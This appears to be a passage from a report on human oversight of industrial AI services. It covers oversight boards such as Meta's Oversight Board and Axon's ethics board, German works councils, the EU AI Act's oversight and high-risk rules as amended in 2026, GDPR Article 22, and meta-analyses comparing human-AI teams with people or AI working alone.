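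An internal review board is only one of the fifteen items, and it depends on several of the others. Suppose an AI that monitors compressors misses a leak, and a technician notices it on a routine visit. Without what Shneiderman calls "audit trails and analysis tools", engineers can't reconstruct what data the AI received. If nobody reports near misses, the board never hears about the leak. External auditors oversee the board, since they can check whether it acted.

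In a 2016 article, Shneiderman divided independent oversight into review of plans before launch, continuous monitoring during use, and investigation after a disaster. Most corporate boards review plans before launch. Continuous monitoring requires people to check the system far more often than a committee meets.

Much of the scheme comes from aviation, where investigators study crashes and publish their findings. Its fifteen measures are sensible, but it doesn't rank them or estimate what each one contributes, so a firm that can afford only five gets little help in choosing.

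### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote mainly for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but a pump manufacturer faces the same choices they analyse.

An oversight board can advise the directors, review new releases, support risk assessments, review how the firm manages risk in general, interpret the firm's ethical principles, and serve as a confidential contact for whistleblowers. More review doesn't always make a firm safer, because other teams may do a risk assessment less thoroughly if they know the board will look at it. This is a serious problem when the board has time only for a quick check.

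A board's legal form determines what it can see and what it can enforce. An internal board gets information more easily because its members know whom to ask, but management can dissolve it and its members may fear for their careers. An external board is more independent and can bind the firm through a contract, but the worst legal consequence for a firm that ignores a ruling is liability for breach of contract. Of the boards surveyed, only Meta's could make binding decisions.

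Decisions about membership cover a board's size and its members' expertise, time and pay. The boards that Schuett and colleagues list had between 8 and 22 members. Members of Meta's board work part-time, reportedly for six-figure salaries. Members of the ethics board at Axon, the American Taser maker, received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two official annual meetings. Someone who reviews an inspection system only twice a year will learn little about it. Schuett and colleagues also advise against letting a firm remove members over the substance of their decisions.

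A board's decision rules can prevent it from acting. Suppose a board of ten needs two thirds of all its members, or seven votes, to suspend a system, and only seven members attend. If each of them independently has an 80% chance of favouring suspension, the motion passes only 21% of the time, because all seven must agree. If a simple majority of those present were enough, it would pass 97% of the time. The rules on who can call a meeting also matter, because a board that meets only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency the company would rather play down.

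An oversight board needs money and information. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the firm pays several years in advance, because a firm that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage. Information is harder to secure. Management may withhold it, deliver it late or hide it in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board combine several sources and check them against one another. In a factory, one of those sources should be a morning spent observing the inspectors at work.

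### Google, Axon and two German firms

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It had eight members and was to meet four times a year. Two of the appointments were controversial and led to employee petitions. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter, and Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it. The failure offers a good deal of evidence about how to appoint members, but because the council never reviewed anything, there is no way to tell from it whether advice from such a body would have been useful.

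Axon's board lasted three years and published two annual reports. In June 2022 the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The members had no vote on the product and influenced it only by resigning. Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

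SAP, whose software many manufacturers use to manage production and orders, has two kinds of board. In September 2018 it published principles for AI, formed an internal steering committee of senior managers and appointed an external advisory panel of five. Of the two, only the committee can change what SAP builds. One of the panel's members, Henning Kagermann, was a former chief executive of SAP and had helped launch Industry 4.0 in Germany. He would have understood the business better than most outsiders, but he was also less independent of SAP.

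Bosch's AI code of February 2020 shows why a board needs to ask what a firm means by its terms. The code allows three arrangements. In one, people make the decisions and AI is only a tool. In another, which Bosch calls "human-in-the-loop", the system decides by itself and a person can override it at any time. This report calls that human on the loop. In the third, which Bosch calls "human-on-the-loop", engineers set the limits in advance and check afterwards, but nobody can step in during the event, as with emergency braking. Before approving a proposal described as "human in the loop", a board should find out what happens to a case if the person does nothing.

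### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board deals with posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads rather than industrial parts, but the system it oversees also uses automated classifiers, routing thresholds and human reviewers. The Board publishes detailed figures about its work.

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Oversight Board, which selects a few cases. Its rulings are binding unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta can refuse but must answer within 60 days. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it added $30 million in 2024 to cover operations through 2027.

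According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Schuett and colleagues put the Board's annual budget at $20 million. On that budget, each decision would have cost about $300,000, although the money also paid for the Board's 48 recommendations in 2024.

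In January 2021, the Board overturned Meta's decision in four of its first five rulings, according to Scoop's *Facebook Oversight Board Makes First Decisions, But System Remains Flawed*. The 2024 report gives no overall reversal rate, but 31 of the 65 decisions it covers were summary decisions, which the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* reserves for cases in which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected them. Meta's original decision was therefore reversed in at least 48% of cases. The Board looks for difficult and important cases, so this figure doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall.

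Other appeal bodies handle far more cases than oversight boards. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) quotes a European Commission count of about 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with the platforms themselves over two years. The platforms reversed about 30% of them. The EU also has independent bodies that issue non-binding decisions on such disputes. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Ordinary complaints processes correct far more individual errors than a board could, so a board has to justify itself by changing the moderation system.

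In a 2021 case, the Board found that Meta's automated systems were removing posts about breast cancer symptoms. Meta then changed its routing rule by deploying a new classifier, which over 28 days in 2023 sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. In another case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software removed the cartoon each time someone posted it. Meta now looks for sudden surges in the removal of harmless content so that it can delete mistaken entries from the bank.

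The Oversight Board's largest inquiry examined cross-check, which gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. The program assigns review according to the stakes, but it left harmful posts up for days or longer while they waited in the queue. The Board made 32 recommendations. The time to resolve a case then fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the queue between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years.

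That report also states that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations, which is generous. The 2024 report reaches a similar share, 74%, by counting recommendations that are still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Its status table, from August 2025, covers 315 recommendations. Published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of them (19%) and partially implemented another 47 (15%). Meta had declined, omitted or reframed 72. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

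Meta can take years to act on a recommendation from the Board. In 2023, after failures during Brazil's elections, the Board asked Meta for a framework to measure how well the company protects elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. In October 2026, after Meta had wrongly acted against an American protest group's account and the Brazilian president's advertising accounts, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only measures of activity, such as the number of accounts it had removed, and no measures of effectiveness.

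### Works councils

A German works council has much narrower interests than an ethics board but considerably more power. Employees can elect one in any establishment with at least five permanent staff eligible to vote. Its rights come from the Works Constitution Act, so management can't abolish it.

Under section 87 of the Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" broadly, to cover any equipment that can record such data, whatever the employer intends to do with it. An employer therefore needs consent for a system that logs which inspector overruled which verdict, and for software that scores reviewers on seeded errors.

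If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. An employer who goes ahead without consent risks a court order to stop using the system, and few ethics boards have comparable powers.

The legislature added rules on AI in 2021. An employer has to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss the effects on employees. The council can also bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the law now presumes the need whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides still have to agree on the expert, the task and the fee.

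These rights concern employees, not the accuracy of the AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see how staff used those accounts, so there was no monitoring for the council to veto. By the same logic, section 87's rule on monitoring gives a council no veto over an inspection model that records nothing about the inspectors, even if the model misses cracks.

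A council can still affect the error rate indirectly, for example by insisting that managers see override figures only for whole teams. But if it refused all data about reviewers, the firm couldn't measure its catch rate. An agreement that permits seeded errors, limits who sees individual results and bans their use in dismissals would probably serve both sides better than a refusal.

### The case for a board, and the objections

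The most obvious argument for an oversight board is its independence, since people from outside a plant gain nothing by lowering a threshold to clear the plant's queue.

Boards can also keep track of incidents that look trivial one at a time. Suppose a certain sensor fault causes the monitoring AI to make a mistake about once a year in each of a firm's 20 plants. In a given year, staff at about three quarters of the plants will see the fault once or not at all, and will probably treat it as bad luck. A board that receives every plant's reports will see about 20 cases a year.

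An oversight board's power to stop a deployment is most useful before launch, when a delay does little harm and nobody depends on the system yet. A board has this power only if a contract, a law or a written delegation from management grants it, and advisory boards usually have none of these.

The objection that boards can't see daily operation is strong. Members read summaries written by people who want approval, and these summaries won't show that inspectors have stopped looking outside the marked areas. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such a board may have causal power without epistemic access. Even Meta's board, which can question the company and has staff who analyse the company's data, reports that it never gets as much access as it would like. The board asked Meta to publish the confidence score at which a classifier removes a post without human review, and Meta has only partly complied.

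The Board's dependence on Meta's management is harder to judge. Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed, and Board members have fixed terms. But Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* quotes Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, as saying that the funding "limits their willingness to push back". It also reports that Meta's January 2025 policy overhaul surprised the Board, which responded with a statement welcoming part of it. Klonick reluctantly gave the Board a C but would still have set it up. The Board's October 2026 statement is blunter, so its timidity may not be permanent.

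Boards are slow. Some of the Board's rulings have taken most of a year, according to Platformer, and even its expedited decisions can take 30 days, while the pump bearing in the earlier example seizes in ten minutes. A board that meets quarterly is also too slow for faults that develop over weeks. If a service handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 4% just after a meeting, about 1,800 extra errors will accumulate before the next meeting.

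All this suggests that a board should not review individual cases but concentrate on decisions that change rarely and affect thousands of cases, such as whether to extend a system to another plant, where to set the threshold and how many reviewers to employ. For most industrial firms, the best compromise looks like an internal committee with written authority to suspend a system, direct access to the directors and a few outside members. Such a committee can get information more easily than a purely external board, and its outside members make it more awkward for management to ignore. This judgement is based on a handful of cases, mostly at technology companies, and a firm whose errors could injure the public has good reason to want a more independent board.

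### Whether boards reduce errors

No study appears to link an oversight board to a lower error rate, in industry or elsewhere. Schuett and colleagues analyse how a board's design might affect risk, but they do not measure the effect, and they call the subject understudied.

Meta's figures come closest to showing that an oversight board reduces errors, but they fall well short. The Board and Meta, which both have an interest in the result, compared periods before and after a change, with no comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. Most of the figures also don't measure errors. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The rise shows that more speech stayed up or that people posted more, not that Meta made fewer mistakes. The extra 1,000 breast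 cancer posts did reach a reviewer, but the Board doesn't report how many the reviewers judged correctly.

A firm with many plants could test a board's effect by placing a random half of them under its review for a year and auditing finished cases in both halves. It would need about 3,800 audited cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the residual error rate from 3% to 2%, and more if the plants differ much. A firm with only four or six plants would struggle to separate the board's effect from ordinary differences between plants.

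### What a board needs each quarter

The Board's complaint about Meta's election figures also applies to factories. The number of parts inspected, alerts raised or overrides recorded measures activity, but to make decisions a board needs figures on whether those inspections, alerts and overrides were correct.

| Information | What the board can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Errors remaining in a random audit of finished cases, by type and seriousness, with the margin of error | Whether the service may continue or expand |
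| Catch rate and false overturn rate, by team or type of fault | Whether review still does more good than harm |
| Cases on each route, reviewers' hours, length of queues | Whether to add staff or change the threshold |
| Takeovers, with the time until someone took the right action | Whether the safe states last long enough |
| Incidents, near misses and complaints from every site | Whether separate events have a common cause |
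| Changes to the model, sensors, products and thresholds | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| Corrections and board decisions still outstanding, each with a responsible person and a date | Whom to ask for an explanation |

Oversight boards can avoid a lot of pointless discussion by considering an audit's margin of error. If an audit of 1,000 cases finds 20 errors, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 1.1% and 2.9%. If an audit of the same size found 15 errors last quarter, the board has no good evidence that the service has become worse and shouldn't demand an explanation for the increase.

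The board should also read some cases in full, such as ten it draws at random itself, because if management picks them, the board will see the ones that went well. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they may reveal that the support agent's replies are correct but nearly unreadable, or that the inspectors' screen hides the part number.

Salgado-Criado expects firms to define acceptable ranges for the measures they monitor and to revise them with experience. Because boards act slowly, a board could use such ranges to decide in advance that a false overturn rate above 5%, or a single missed crack in a brake part, returns the system to full review. It could also name the person on each shift who must order that review. That person can then act as soon as the limit is crossed, without waiting for a meeting or asking the plant manager.

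## What the law requires of human oversight

The main European Union law on human oversight of AI is the AI Act of 2024, which EU lawmakers amended in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act sets a minimum level of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The share in industrial services may well be lower.

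### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For an inspection system, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the factory. A factory that builds a system for its own use is both.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition with the 2026 amendments, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

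The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, meaning a firm that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work. If the firm has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the firm must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

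Together the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, although the match is approximate:

| Condition | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to override the output and stop the system | Authority |
| Epistemic access | Information about the system's limits, and output that people can interpret | Competence and training |
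| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | "Necessary support" |
| Fitting intentions | – | – |

The last row is empty because neither article deals with what reviewers want or what their employer rewards. A shift leader whose bonus depends on output could have all the training and authority that Article 26 requires and still dismiss borderline alarms.

Neither article generally requires a human in the loop. A person who watches the system and can stop it may be enough, if that suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The articles also set no performance standard, such as a minimum catch rate or a limit on alarms per hour. A regulator who thinks a control room is understaffed would therefore have to argue that its operators can't oversee the system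 "effectively" or lack "necessary support".

### Whether anyone can meet or test the duty on automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but not the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which reviewers also make. A cautious provider could design its system to encourage doubt, for example with frequent warnings that the output may be wrong. The deployer would then bear the losses when its reviewers overturn correct outputs.

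They mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong firm, or at least on only one of the two. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and the pace of the line, which also affect automation bias. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that regulators should instead demand measures that make the bias less likely.

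Oversight requirements are also hard to enforce. A regulator can rarely show that a particular decision resulted from automation bias, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have found the case hard. For many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody can say with certainty what the right answer was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such requirements.

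The duty is easier to test in factory inspection than in most settings, because a factory can find out whether a casting is cracked. Suppose inspectors working alone miss 10% of a set of cracked castings, while similar inspectors who first see the AI's wrong verdict of "sound" miss 30%. The 20-point difference measures the effect of the wrong advice, and nobody has to explain any single decision. About 60 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. However, the Act sets no limit on how large the difference may be, and a result from the provider's laboratory may not hold in a plant where the line runs twice as fast.

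A system that passed such a test would still need other safeguards. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

### Which industrial services are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires that product to undergo an independent conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The second applies when the system's use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes worker management and critical infrastructure.

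The Omnibus narrowed the first route. Under a new rule, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency, performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, reproducing the official text). This exclusion doesn't cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the rules just by describing a system as an efficiency tool.

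The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the Omnibus but make much the same distinction, give examples of safety components. One is a vision system that detects a person in a robot's working area and stops the robot. Another is an AI system that manages the timing of lift doors, even if the provider meant only to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. The draft counts false negatives and false positives as malfunctions, but it doesn't count purely financial loss or slightly worse service as danger.

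Applied to the four example services, the rules give roughly this result:

| Service | Usually outside | Possibly high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Checks for scratches, colour or misprinted logos | A camera system that also keeps people safe around the machine |
| Predictive maintenance | Timing repairs to avoid lost production | Detecting wear in a part whose failure could injure someone, with no separate safeguard |
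| Remote monitoring | Tracking energy use or performance | Predicting dangerous pressure and shutting the equipment down |
| Customer and order support | Answering questions, processing orders and claims | Rarely, unless the agent can also control dangerous equipment |

An AI system that falls outside the exclusion for quality control is not automatically high-risk. The Commission's draft describes a safety component as part of a regulated product. An AI that looks for cracks in brake parts deals with safety, but it stays in the factory and is not part of the brake. It may be part of an inspection machine, but an ordinary inspection machine probably doesn't need an independent assessment. On this reading, Article 14 would not apply to the system, even though checking brake parts is one of the most safety-critical jobs an inspection model can do. The laws on vehicle safety and product liability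 still cover the brake itself.

Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. The draft guidelines list detecting worn parts as a possible safety function where neglect could lead to physical harm. Yet the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples for networks such as water and electricity, puts predictive maintenance of gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The two can be reconciled if the classification depends on whether something else would prevent the accident. A firm that relies on this argument should check that the other safeguard works and that nobody removed it after the AI was installed.

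### Power grids, water and the operator who only gets a warning

Annex III treats critical infrastructure as a separate category. It covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, and so is one that detects anomalies in a power grid to support shutdown decisions.

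Other examples on the Commission's list are hard to distinguish from these. An AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. The Commission adds that no outage results if the system "wrongly indicates" one. This addresses false alarms well, but not misses. Operators used to the warnings may make errors of omission because they look less carefully for trouble the AI hasn't flagged. Article 14 is particularly concerned with systems that advise people, yet this system falls outside it partly because it only advises.

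### AI that manages the reviewers

The Commission is stricter where AI affects workers. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The reason, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57*, is that such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final one. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include a scheduler that gives the best shifts to the workers with the best records, and a ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists on paper but appeals rarely change a driver's pay. An AI that tracks parcels and alerts an employee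 to a wrong label is not high-risk, because it supports workers and doesn't evaluate them.

The software around a factory's inspectors could therefore be high-risk even if the inspection model is not. Learned deferral, for example, allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour if it predicts each inspector's accuracy and assigns cases accordingly. An AI that scores inspectors on seeded errors evaluates their performance. A spreadsheet that counts missed errors for a whole team is much less likely to fall under the Act, which is another reason to report results by team.

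Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, so the consent rights of German works councils continue to apply.

### Machinery and the missing duty on deployers

Before the Omnibus, a manufacturer that put a high-risk AI into a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's list of product laws (Annex I), so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. Its existing rules on stop controls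 and remote supervision will therefore apply for up to about a year and a half before the AI requirements do.

The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules have to reflect. The list includes the section containing Article 14, so manufacturers will still have to design for oversight, but it omits Article 26. As the text stands, a factory that runs a machine with a high-risk AI system would have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent people with authority to oversee it, unless the system also falls under Annex III. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train people who use machines, but it wasn't written with automation bias in mind. Omitting Article 26 looks like a gap, because the deployer controls many of the causes of poor oversight.

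The gap may affect few machines for now. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, says relatively few are expected to meet the high-risk threshold at present. It cites conversations with industry but gives no count.

### Later dates and late standards

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as worker management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding.

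Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A shift scheduler that a plant buys in 2028 could therefore be exempt because another customer bought the same model in 2027. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigns, including some that would improve oversight.

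The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

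There is no harmonised standard for human oversight yet. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold deployers as well as providers accountable. A useful standard would also specify how to measure a catch rate and a false overturn rate, because firms can't compare their oversight if each chooses its own test.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. That describes the new dates fairly, but it is less accurate for machinery makers, who now have a different law to follow. Nobody can judge that law until the Commission has written the new requirements.

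### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers whether or not their AI is high-risk. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

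For most inspection and support services, this is now the AI Act's only rule on the reviewer's competence. A one-hour course might satisfy it even if the inspectors catch no more errors afterwards. Lawmakers argued that a stricter duty would burden small firms, which is understandable, but a firm that wants effective reviewers will have to set its own standard.

### Customers' rights: disclosure, human involvement and a human agent

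Customer support is rarely high-risk, but customers still have some rights. According to Publics.bg's *ЕК публикува насоки за новите изисквания за прозрачност при изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems so that people learn when they are dealing directly with one. This duty clearly covers chatbots, but probably not replies that an AI drafts and a support agent checks and sends, because the customer is then dealing with the agent. It also makes sense to tell customers when a worker takes over a chat. The duty doesn't entitle customers to a human agent.

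Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to such a right. It generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an exception allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The Omnibus leaves this protection in place alongside the AI Act.

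Article 22 doesn't apply when an AI accepts or rejects a casting, because that isn't a decision about a person. It could apply if an AI dismissed a worker or refused a private customer credit for an expensive repair. Setting a delivery date would hardly ever affect a customer significantly enough for the article to apply.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". According to guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider the relevant data. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives it relies on it heavily. A low override rate is a warning sign but not proof of a breach, since the AI may be accurate. Records of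 what reviewers looked at, and of how often they catch errors planted to test them, would be better evidence.

Some countries go further. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025, Law 10/2025, forbids the firms it covers from relying only on automated answering and lets callers ask for a person. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy, and gives them a year to adapt. It mainly protects consumers, so a manufacturer that supports other businesses should check whether its customers are covered. Firms that have to offer human agents also need enough of them, because the right to speak to a person is of little use to callers who have to wait an hour.

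### The United Kingdom and the United States

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Machinery Regulation under the post-Brexit arrangements, so the new AI requirements for machinery will apply there. The EU wants the rest of the AI Act to apply in Northern Ireland too, but the British government had not decided by August 2026. It plans to align Great Britain's machinery rules with the EU's, and it expects most manufacturers to comply with EU requirements anyway because they sell in the EU. On personal data, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. It permits more automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention, and a decision still counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved.

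The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14. Requirements come from states, industry regulators and individual agreements. The terms of Utah's prescription pilots, for example, are narrower than the AI Act but far more exact, because they set numerical requirements for the review.

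## Whether human oversight reduces errors

Lawmakers who require human oversight assume that a person will catch some of the AI's mistakes without adding as many new ones. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, and the results depend a good deal on what they compare the human-AI team with.

### The choice of baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. This was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so a firm already running the AI by itself would have lost accuracy by adding people. The same researchers used the same design to test the classification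 of bird photographs, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone reached 81%, and people with the AI reached 90%.

The right baseline depends on the decision a firm is making. If the law or caution rules out letting the AI decide alone, the firm should compare the human-AI combination with people working alone. If the firm already has an AI and is considering adding a human reviewer, it should compare the combination with the AI alone, which is the baseline in the formula for remaining errors. If the firm can choose freely among all three arrangements, the combination needs to beat both people alone and the AI alone. This is the hardest test, and it requires measuring both.

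Comparing people with and without AI assistance can understate the AI's potential value if the AI isn't also tested alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the model alone scored 92%, which suggests that the physicians made little use of its ability.

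### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different measures on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

A small correction adjusts for small samples. A positive g means that the combination did better than the baseline.

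| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.64 means the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one. A g of −0.23 means the average human-AI combination did better than only about 41% of results from the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

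The last two rows matter most for oversight. Where the AI was better alone, the baseline is the AI, so −0.54 estimates the effect of giving a person the final say over a better-performing AI. Where people were better alone, the combination beat them and therefore beat the AI by even more. In these experiments, human involvement improved on the AI's results when people were better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

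Inspection is a decision task, since the reviewer chooses between "sound" and "faulty". Writing a reply to a customer is a creation task. The outlook seems better for creation tasks, but that estimate rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average, so the gains from heatmaps at the Siemens plant may not be typical.

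### How far to trust the average

About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 poorly predicts the result in any particular factory. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

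The average mostly reflects systems in which a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which made up more than 95% of the total. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also makes the baseline slightly too high. If people and the AI are equally good and each score is the mean of 50 independent measurements, the higher score will overstate true performance by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias is largest when the two are close, and it is too small to explain a g of −0.54.

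Most studies, like the unweighted formula for remaining errors, treat scrapping a good part and missing a crack as equally bad, which is a more serious problem for industry. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

The reported gains over people working alone may also be overstated. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which suggests that researchers or journals favoured positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared human-AI combinations with the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

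### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. This time AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

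People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but was still significant. Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that an AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

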